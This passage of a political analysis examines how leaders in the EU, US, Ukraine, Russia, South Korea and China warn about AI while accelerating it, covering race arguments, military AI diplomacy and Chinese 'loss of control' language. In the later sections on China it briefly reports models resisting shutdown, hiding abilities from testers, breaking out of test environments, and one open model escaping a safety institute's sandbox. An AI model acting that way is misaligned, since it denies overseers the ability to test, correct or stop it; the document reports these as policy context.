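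In this law, "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring software, which can be biased, rather than to catastrophe. Separate rules, in force since August 2025, require the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one. The 2026 amendments left those duties in place, so von der Leyen kept the part of the Act that answers her 2023 warning while delaying the high-risk rules. This gives some support to Nicolas Kayser-Bril's complaint that talk of catastrophe pushes present harms aside. It also suggests that von der Leyen's warning was more than borrowed rhetoric, since the EU still places binding duties on frontier developers, which neither Britain nor the American federal government does.

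### The United States from Trump's campaign to his Action Plan

Donald Trump sounded alarmed about AI as a candidate. In a television interview in February 2024 he called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", according to The Hill's *Trump*. The longer quotation in The Washington Times (2024) shows that he was upset about a fake video of him making a speech about somebody's product, not warning of catastrophe. He came closer to such a warning in June on the podcaster Logan Paul's show, where he agreed that AI was alarming and mentioned people who say it will take over the human race. He then said that America had to take the lead over China.

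On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order and its reporting rule. The next day he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House as they announced Stargate, and said he would use emergency declarations to help them get power stations built. On 23 January he signed a new order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Securitisation usually produces exceptional measures against a threat, but Trump offered them to speed up the technology he had called dangerous.

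His vice-president, JD Vance, explained the policy to foreign governments at the Paris summit, telling them he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. He warned European governments against tightening rules on American firms and against buying technology from authoritarian regimes. He also said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were often companies with an established position to protect. Kayser-Bril, who wants much stricter regulation, makes nearly the same accusation.

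In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with more than ninety proposals, including quicker permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. Its opening page claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the military benefits. Three days later China's premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The American plan also acknowledges that developers poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems. It recommends research into interpreting and controlling them, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It therefore treats the control problem chiefly as an obstacle to adoption.

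Most of the policies that race framing predicts appeared within a year, with the exception of chip export policy. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI processor, to approved customers in China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. A government that believed its own talk of a race for dominance would have been unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips, so commerce must have been part of the motive.

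### Turning danger into a reason for speed

Vance ended his Paris speech by talking about the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He argued that if governments held themselves back from other dangerous things, such as AI, they would alter "the very future of the project that Lafayette and the American Founders" began. By this reasoning, the more dangerous a weapon is, the more urgent it is for the right people to have it.

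The comparison works for misuse, because a terrorist or a hostile government with a powerful AI system is dangerous much like an enemy with a sabre. But it fails for loss of control, because a sabre never acts against the person holding it. If researchers are right that nobody can yet reliably control highly autonomous AI, that danger exists no matter who has the system.

Three months later Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He feared that Americans would then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. This is a better argument than the one about the sabre, because Vance accepted that a pause might be desirable and objected only to pausing alone. A leader who sincerely held this view would have wanted to ask Beijing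 whether it would pause too, but through early 2026 the Trump administration proposed no reciprocal limit on AI development.

Starmer made a milder version of the same argument. He said that public services often missed large opportunities because people feared a small risk, and that the "far bigger risk" was being left behind by countries that went ahead. He was talking about hospitals and council offices rather than runaway machines, but he had still replaced the danger of using AI with the danger of not using it, which makes any caution a risk.

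### The argument for racing

Many serious people believe that superintelligence is dangerous and that the United States should therefore get there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring decisive military power, and he did not trust the Chinese government with it. He also argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of that time to work on safety, while one only weeks ahead could not risk pausing.

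Suppose, as an invented example, that China and the United States would both reach a dangerous level of AI in five years. If the United States speeds up and gets there in three, it can keep the system locked away and study how to control it for two years before China catches up. Researchers have five years to prepare either way, but speeding up lets them spend the last two experimenting on the real system. If export controls on chips also delay China until year seven, researchers get seven years, four of them with the system.

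The argument is strong if somebody will build superintelligence anyway, because a country that holds back alone then leaves the decisions to a government that may be more reckless or more oppressive. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a larger lead allows more safety, supports part of this argument.

This argument works, however, only if the leader holds the system back once it is built. If American companies release it in year three, researchers have had three years to prepare instead of five, and the race has made everyone less safe. By early 2026 no senior American official had said how large a lead would be enough, or what the country would do with it. The decision would also rest partly with the companies. The United States might be many months ahead of China while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were only weeks apart, and none of them could pause for long without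 losing customers to the others. A president would have to stop all of them at once, and Trump had revoked the one rule that required them to tell officials what they were building.

Defenders can answer that a government facing a truly frightening system would act, by emergency order if necessary, and that the Action Plan's testing and control research prepares for that day. That is possible, but the warning signs might be ambiguous while the commercial losses from acting were certain, and officials would have spent years saying that the country could not risk slowing down.

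The argument works equally well for China. A Chinese official could have argued that China was the more careful developer because it made companies register chatbots with the state before offering them to the public, while Washington had just abolished its reporting rule. Americans would find this unconvincing because most Chinese controls concern political content, and Chinese officials presumably find the American case unconvincing too. If both governments accept the argument and speed up, both arrive in year three, neither has a lead, and researchers have lost two years.

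A state that expected to lose the AI race permanently might act before that happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state making a bid for AI monopoly would invite sabotage of its data centres, perhaps by cyberattack or missile. They propose that each power deter the others from making such a bid, while still competing through export controls and more domestic chip production.

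The two camps disagree most about whether one country's speed changes another's. If shortages of chips set China's pace, American acceleration does little harm, and China did have far less computing power than the United States. If China responds by arriving a year sooner, the United States has gained a year with the system and everyone has lost a year of preparation. In at least one clear case, the American government responded to Chinese progress in this way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that nearly matched the best American ones, and American technology shares fell sharply. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, which he said needed to concentrate on competing to win.

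## Warnings about AI weapons from countries building them, 2024 to 2026

JD Vance feared that if the United States paused its AI development, China would not. Ukraine is already at war with its rival, and Russia has been attacking it with whatever it can build since February 2022. Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, have all warned about AI while their own armies adopt it. They mostly warn about weapons that work as intended. This danger is closer than superintelligence, and governments have been negotiating over parts of it since 2014.

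### Zelensky and Ukraine's drones

On 24 September 2025 Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because it included AI. He wanted global rules on AI in weapons and called them as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to UN News (2025).

Zelenskyy was mainly afraid of what people would do with the machines. He said drones would soon be attacking people with "no human involved, except the few who control AI systems" (OPB, *Ukraine's Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race*, 2025). He was describing killing that becomes cheap enough for almost anyone, rather than a loss of control, since people would still command the drones. He also said that tens of thousands of people now knew how to kill professionally with drones, and that North Korea had just announced a drone test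 of its own (Newsday, 2025).

Zelensky asked other governments for rules and for help in stopping Russia, which he presented as the cheapest way to end the arms race. He offered no limits on Ukraine's own weapons and proposed exporting them so that other countries could defend themselves with systems tested in war. He defended this by saying that a nation that wants peace still has to work on weapons because "weapons decide who survives" (Euronews (2025)).

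Ukraine is interested in autonomy because enemy jammers cut the radio link that pilots use to steer small attack drones by video, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Ukrainian engineers solved this by letting the pilot mark the target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone to it without a signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

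By her count, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance, and she found no fully autonomous weapons at the front. The numbers rose quickly after that. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. A month earlier, Ukraine had smuggled 117 drones into Russia to attack bombers at their bases. Its security service said that software flew the drones along planned routes when they lost their signal. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine would let allies train AI models on its combat data.

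Ukraine has been cautious about accepting limits. In December 2024, ten months before Zelensky's speech, it abstained when the General Assembly voted for more talks on autonomous weapons, though it signed a voluntary declaration on military AI in February 2026. Sincere fear would explain his warning well, since he could fear these weapons and still refuse to limit Ukraine's alone while Russia is racing to build them. But he was also appealing for support from governments that might tire of the war, and saying that Russia's invasion endangered everyone gave them a reason to keep helping.

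### Putin's warnings from 2024 to 2026

Putin talked about AI and human extinction in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024. According to the Kremlin's transcript, he said that nuclear states had begun to come to terms with one another once they realised that careless use of their weapons could wipe out humanity. He said that nobody could stop research on AI, any more than people could have stopped the use of gunpowder. AOL's *Five key moments from Tucker Carlson's interview with Putin* quotes him as saying that once governments saw a threat in AI's "unbridled and uncontrolled development", they would need "an international agreement on how to regulate these things".

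The history is roughly right, at least for the test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis. But Putin described an agreement that would come after governments had recognised the threat, and he proposed nothing for the meantime. His domestic message that year was about keeping up. In November 2024 he said that AI could not be banned and that Russia must develop a "sovereign" version based on its own algorithms and laws. The education ministry rushed these remarks into a patriotic lesson for pupils in grades 8 to 11, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024). He had also made his 2017 remark about ruling the world to schoolchildren. In December 2024 he told AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, that Russia must compete on equal terms in the global race for "strong" AI, meaning AI with general, human-like abilities. The bank's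 president had just shown him round its GigaChat display, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024).

In August 2026 the state broadcaster RT reported in a headline that Putin did not fear threats from AI. The headline was based on a joke he made to young scientists in Novosibirsk. He had asked them what threats AI might pose, and when a student told him he had nothing to be afraid of, he smiled and replied that he had never been afraid of anything. The exchange is poor evidence of his views, except that he raised the subject himself.

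His gravest warning came on 1 October 2026 at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, where he speaks to Russian and foreign specialists. He called the limits of AI in security "a question of humanity's survival" and asked for an honest professional discussion between countries, according to the news site Life.ru. The state news agency Prime reported him as saying that AI had already made decisions by itself, in both military and civilian use. According to the newspaper Vedomosti, he also said that modern technology had raised the possibility of universal destruction, either through conflict or through a loss of control over technological processes. That last remark was about technology in general, but together his remarks amount to a warning of catastrophe, unlike what he said in 2017.

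In the same session in which he asked for humanitarian limits on new weapons, Putin threatened to use the weapons Russia already had. He said that no other country had weapons like Russia's and that, if anyone directly attacked Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic, the question of using all of them would arise "inevitably and immediately", according to the state agency RIA Novosti.

Eight weeks later, on 26 November, he returned to AI Journey. He said AI had reached a qualitatively new level of autonomy (RIA Novosti), but he did not treat this as a reason for caution. He promised to spread AI through every area of the economy and people's lives, according to Sputnik International's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He ordered large and small nuclear power plants to supply its electricity and proposed updating the national AI strategy to 2036.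 He acknowledged that AI could become an even more powerful weapon, but opposed "excessive prohibitions".

At AI Journey, Putin dwelt on the danger of foreign control. He said Russia must never be in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working, Lenta.ru reported. He also worried that models trained on foreign values would quietly spread those values to millions of Russians. He wanted Russia to build its own models and decide for itself what counts as safe. This fits the theory that leaders use the threat to justify state control, and it resembles his warning at Valdai about "digital totalitarianism" imposed through other people's algorithms (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government newspaper). But he also played down the value of the most advanced models, telling the conference that they needed huge investments whose commercial success nobody could guarantee. That view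 suits Russia because it cannot afford such investments.

Russia is far behind in frontier models but not in drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself, using an Nvidia computing module on a Chinese-made board. The agency has an interest in making Russia look reckless, but it also published details of the drone's parts. In November 2025 Russia established a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems.

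Russia voted against every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025. Its diplomats argue that existing law is enough and that the subject belongs in a smaller forum in Geneva, where any country can block a decision. Putin therefore gave up nothing by calling for discussion. He could have told his diplomats to abstain if he had wanted limits on the weapons he called a matter of survival.

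### Lee Jae-myung at the Security Council

Lee spoke in New York on the same day as Zelensky. South Korea held the rotating presidency of the Security Council that month, and Lee chaired a debate on AI and international peace. He compared AI to a tiger cub, borrowing the image from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He said it could grow into a beast that devours people or into Derpy, the lovable tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. He wanted governments to work together so that it became the second.

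The warning was mild, and he asked the other members for little beyond cooperation. The United States still objected. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in the debate that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

Lee offered a meeting, and five weeks later South Korea hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit at Gyeongju. Leaders there adopted an AI initiative that both the United States and China accepted. It covered innovation, skills and infrastructure, and placed no limits on anyone.

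At home Lee was trying to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. During the APEC meetings Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the government and companies such as Samsung. Lee also proposed raising defence spending by about 8 per cent, partly to rebuild the armed forces around AI. Three days before he chaired the debate, he wrote on Facebook that fifty soldiers with AI combat robots, autonomous drones and precision missiles could handle hundreds or even thousands of enemies.

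He wanted this partly because South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, and its army is running out of recruits while North Korea's still has more than a million soldiers. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models but exempts systems used only for defence.

The pursuit of status explains much of Lee's conduct, as it did Rishi Sunak's. A country that cannot match American or Chinese spending can still gain influence by chairing international meetings. But South Korea has also done less prominent diplomatic work. With the Netherlands, it sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on military AI as a whole, which passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It has also kept signing declarations that the larger powers have abandoned. None of these texts would stop it from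 building the robots Lee described, so we cannot tell whether it would accept one that did.

### What Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on the sidelines of an APEC summit. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's separate account contained the same points, but the two leaders did not sign a document.

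The sentence took at least two years of diplomacy. In 2022 the United States declared that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and Britain and France made similar commitments. American officials then urged China and Russia to do the same. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, newspapers predicted a joint pledge, but the leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva for one day in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

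China agreed to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons when most other channels were failing, and with a US president who had two months left in office. That was a real diplomatic result, but neither leader gave up a weapon, a plan or a research programme. The United States had already adopted the rule, and Biden had repeated it in a framework for government AI three weeks before Lima. There was no sign that Xi had ever considered letting a machine launch his missiles.

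The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it, which the American policy does mention. The omission matters because false information caused the most famous near-disaster with an automated system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites and computers reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the computers and launched, humans would still have been in control of the decision.

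Biden and Xi did not define human control, provide for inspections or set up a body to continue the discussion. They said nothing about AI systems that might hunt submarines or attack a rival's command centres, either of which could push a leader towards launching early. The pledge binds no other country, and Russia, which has the most warheads, took no part.

### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

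Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has drafted elements of a possible agreement. The draft covers systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, states would ban systems that cannot be made to comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

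The definition is hard to apply. When a Ukrainian pilot marks a tank and software flies the drone the last few hundred metres, a person has selected the target, so the drone probably doesn't meet the definition. The V2U would meet it if it works as Ukrainian intelligence said. But both kinds of drone could use the same camera and similar software, and an update might turn the first kind into the second.

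The Geneva group works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty therefore also took the matter to the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority, though they are not binding. Other governments, led at first by the Netherlands and South Korea, started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover military uses of AI from targeting to logistics. The table covers both efforts.

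| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution, December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | For | Abstained | Against |
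| UN resolution, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 countries | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Support at the UN has stayed high overall but has fallen among the countries with the largest military AI programmes. The American position changed when a new president took office. In the 2025 resolution, states urged the Geneva group to finish its draft text with a view to future negotiations, and 42 countries had already said in September that the draft was a good enough basis for starting them.

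Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. At the conference, as in the group, either Russia or the United States alone could block a move to treaty negotiations. By early December 2026 there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

The ideas in the REAIM texts are sensible, but all are voluntary. Governments at The Hague agreed that military AI should be used responsibly and that more discussion was needed. In Seoul they added that humans should remain involved in the use of nuclear weapons and that AI must not help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. In A Coruña, Spain, the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They would share information about how they supervise these systems only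 where national security allowed it.

Of the 85 countries at A Coruña, 50 did not sign. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be more restricted than an adversary. He added that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to agree on its responsible use.

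### Why the nuclear pledge was easier

A president who let software decide on nuclear war would give up his most important power and gain almost nothing, since a human can already order a launch within minutes. In the game described earlier, if the rival keeps its promise to leave that decision to humans, a country does better by keeping the promise too than by breaking it. The promise does not need inspectors, and nobody could check from outside how a country has wired its command system. The IAEA, the 1963 test ban and the 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, all depended on some way of checking compliance.

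With drones, the incentives are reversed. If Bondar's estimates are right, an army that gives up autonomous guidance needs at least three and a half times as many drones to hit the same targets. Its soldiers would suffer the consequences within days. Cheating on a ban would also be easy to hide, because inspectors would have to read the code in millions of cheap, single-use drones. Even a leader as alarmed as Zelensky could hardly accept a ban unless he trusted Russia to keep it.

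The number of parties also mattered, since Biden and Xi needed only each other's consent. A narrow subject was probably not enough by itself to secure agreement. In late 2025 Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which includes the warning systems that the Lima sentence left out. More than 110 countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against. Nuclear states have been willing to promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but much less willing to let other countries discuss the systems that inform that decision.

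The pledge may be worth something even if neither side was tempted to break it, because the temptation could grow. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker. A government that feared a sudden AI-assisted attack on its command centres might reconsider leaving that step to people, and Xi or a successor would then have to break a public promise in order to automate it.

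Trump and Xi may already have agreed to a wider version of the pledge. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although neither government put this in writing after the talks. "Involved" is a looser word than "control", because a soldier who launches a drone and lets it choose its own target is still involved in the decision.

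## China's warnings about loss of control, 2023 to 2026

The word "control" is also ambiguous in Beijing, where officials have used it for keeping machines obedient, keeping chatbots within political limits and making chips at home. Between 2023 and 2026 the first meaning became more prominent in what China's leaders said about AI. The table lists the words they used for the danger on seven occasions.

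| Date | Occasion | Words for the danger | Immediate audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | National Security Commission, chaired by Xi | "worst-case and extreme scenarios" | Party officials |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Risks that require AI to stay under human control | Foreign governments |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier, in Davos | A "gray rhino" | Executives and foreign governments |
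| April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Party leaders |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier, in Shanghai | Security risks | Foreign governments and companies |
| January 2026 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | Technology out of control (技术失控) | Party leaders |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Shanghai | "loss of control" (失控) | Foreign leaders and the public |

### From political security to loss of control

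The National Security Commission, a Communist Party body, met on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but the commission's concern about AI was different. According to PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures*, it asked in a single sentence for efforts "to safeguard political security" and for better governance of internet data and AI. In party language, political security means above all the party's hold on power. The extreme scenarios the commission mentioned concerned China's security in general, not AI specifically.

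In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

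Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China. In it, the government asked developers to keep AI under human control and supported a UN institution to govern the technology. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI. Since then, China has combined its calls for human control with complaints about American restrictions.

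Ding told the World Economic Forum on 21 January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a gray rhino, a large and obvious danger that people ignore. As a deputy, he is not a national leader in the sense used here. His statement still comes closest to the assurance game described earlier, because he said the danger lay in the race itself and asked for common rules, though he did not say what China would stop doing.

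In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held its second study session on AI. Specialists discussed it in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, noted that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that the official summary devoted a whole paragraph to safety instead of the usual sentence or two. Xi asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, but he did not name a particular technology or scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University found no mention of general-purpose AI or superintelligence. She added that the professor who lectured the Politburo was an expert in computer vision, not in the chatbots and agents that had changed the field.

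When Li proposed the world AI cooperation organisation that July, he said AI development must be weighed against security risks, as The Star's *Human control in AI race* reported, and asked for a global framework "as soon as possible".

On 30 January 2026 Xi gave the Politburo a more specific warning. The session was about "industries of the future", which he presented as a way to gain a competitive edge, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026). In the Chinese text of his speech, which appeared in June, he also told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology getting out of control, breakdowns of ethics and the misuse of data. He was speaking about new technologies in general.

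The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chinese regulators warned in a September 2024 safety framework that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 edition, they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi used this language about sixteen months after his technical agencies did, which gives some support to the theory that leaders repeat what experts tell them. Chinese experts work largely through the state, so the theory could hold in China even if companies didn't plant the idea.

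### Reading the July 2026 speech

Xi's sentence about loss of control comes near the end of his address, after the offers of aid. In the Chinese version, he said that the more AI advances "a thousand li a day" (a li is about half a kilometre), the more correct its direction must be, the more precise its regulation, and the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. The official English begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must", which loses the proportion between speed and safeguards. Xi took the speed as given and called for safeguards to keep up with it. He made the same point by comparing AI to a horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Chinese text calls it a "thousand-li horse", the legendary animal that covers that distance in a day, whereas Zhang's horse was a runaway.

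Shikong (失控), "loss of control", is an ordinary Chinese word also used for crowds and prices. Xi did not say who or what would escape control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, wrote in DigiChina's forum on the speech that the word probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and that this was Xi's first known use of it about AI. She was not convinced that he shares the worries of AI safety researchers. A day earlier, the party's main theoretical journal had carried an essay that treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

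"Controllable", or kekong (可控), is older and vaguer. Arcesati lists three things it may mean: political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The third meaning is clearest in the longer phrase zizhu kekong (自主可控), "independent and controllable", which Xi used in April 2025 about chips and basic software that foreigners could not cut off. In his Shanghai speech, "controllable" probably means human control of machines. He did not use the longer phrase there, and both times he said "controllable" he paired it with "safe". The first time, he went on to explain that AI must always remain under human control.

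It is still unclear which humans he had in mind. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, wrote that one of the party's fears is that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's. The two are hard to separate for a government that regards itself as the proper authority over everything important in the country. The party would lack control of a model that disobeyed its operators in a state laboratory, and also of one that obeyed dissidents, though the second would still be under human control.

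Xi also asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险). These are regulators' terms, and TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explains them in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from defects in the models, data and computers. Application risks come from how people use AI. Secondary risks are AI's wider effects on society, culture and ethics, including the possibility that it escapes human control. Xi also covered application risks by calling for action against "abuses and malicious use".

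Both of Xi's categories therefore include loss of control. A model that takes permissions without authorisation, deceives its evaluators or refuses to shut down is an inherent risk, while an AI that people can no longer control at all is a secondary one. This supports Arcesati's suggestion that the distinction may show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But the categories are very broad. TC260's inherent risks also include models that produce illegal content, and countries that use export controls to cut off chip supplies. Under the official definition, Xi's phrase could refer to uncontrolled AI, illegal content or American export controls.

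In his next sentence, Xi complained openly about the embargo. He said governments should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, call this a longstanding Chinese grievance. Xi moved from human control to American restrictions with the words "at the same time", so a foreign government that wanted to take up his offer on safety would have to expect chips on the agenda too. Washington would find that hard to accept, because it treats its lead in chips as a reason it can be careful.

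The Chinese government's own summaries left out the sentence that most interested foreign analysts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) and Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) both omit it, although they keep the demand that AI stay under human control. Summaries usually drop closing rhetoric, so the omission is weak evidence that officials considered the sentence minor, but it does suggest that they were not trying to make news with it.

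### What the government was doing meanwhile

In August 2025, between Li's speech and Xi's, the State Council issued its opinions on AI Plus, which set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese regulators also worry more about agents than about any other AI systems. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, described AI Plus as a "flywheel" in which innovation and adoption drive each other. It argued that the industry could grow well only with a "safety core", which makes safety a condition for continued fast adoption.

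According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), China had over 6,200 AI companies, and its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Xi told officials AI was an "epoch-making" transformation and called for a "whole-of-nation" effort. He also warned provinces against reckless spending, but his concern was that earlier data centres had stood idle, not that the technology was dangerous. The new Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes AI a priority. In his Politburo speech Xi asked for more public investment, better tax policy and long-term private capital for future industries.

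Support for open models is harder to reconcile with fear of losing control. Developers of an open-weight model publish the model file, so anyone can download and change it, and nobody can recall it. Xi encouraged open source at the Shanghai conference. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the event, and said its 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, would make it the world's largest open model. In August the model got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Straits Times.

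Chinese regulators know the risks of open models. TC260 wrote that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that its makers cannot repair every copy. Sheehan and Singer found the equivalent passage in the 2025 framework significant because no authoritative Chinese document had discussed the dangers of open models before. However, they called its proposed remedy, a stronger assessment of security flaws, unsatisfying. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave the commercial reason for releasing open models anyway, arguing in DigiChina's forum that cheap American ones are scarce, so China has a rare chance to make the rest of the world depend on its technology.

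In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Users were to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. By August the government had also written nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

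TC260 published its third framework on 14 September, two months after Xi's speech. Its experts set out to answer the four questions about thinking machines that opened the speech, and they copied his sentence on laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word. They went further than Xi in describing the danger, writing that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and that whether it would outrun human foresight and control needed "attention and vigilance". They cited industry reports of models that resisted being switched off, hid their abilities from testers or broke into real systems outside the test. The framework also makes innovation the "first priority". A law professor explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark.

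In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported 40 new entries, 23 of them in AI, and said companies had been required to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. The draft covers top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). AsiaOne reported that technology already released as open source would be exempt, that open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim.

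Three months after Xi condemned overly broad uses of national security in AI, his ministries proposed their own restrictions. Arcesati had written in July that talk of such controls could come from worry about unsafe models or about losing know-how. The draft seems to fit the second explanation better. Companies could keep building and using the most powerful models at home, and open release would get lighter treatment even though it is the only kind of export that nobody can reverse. The draft also covers chip design, which is irrelevant to keeping AI under control but clearly matters in China's competition with the United States.

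### Does the danger justify more control at home?

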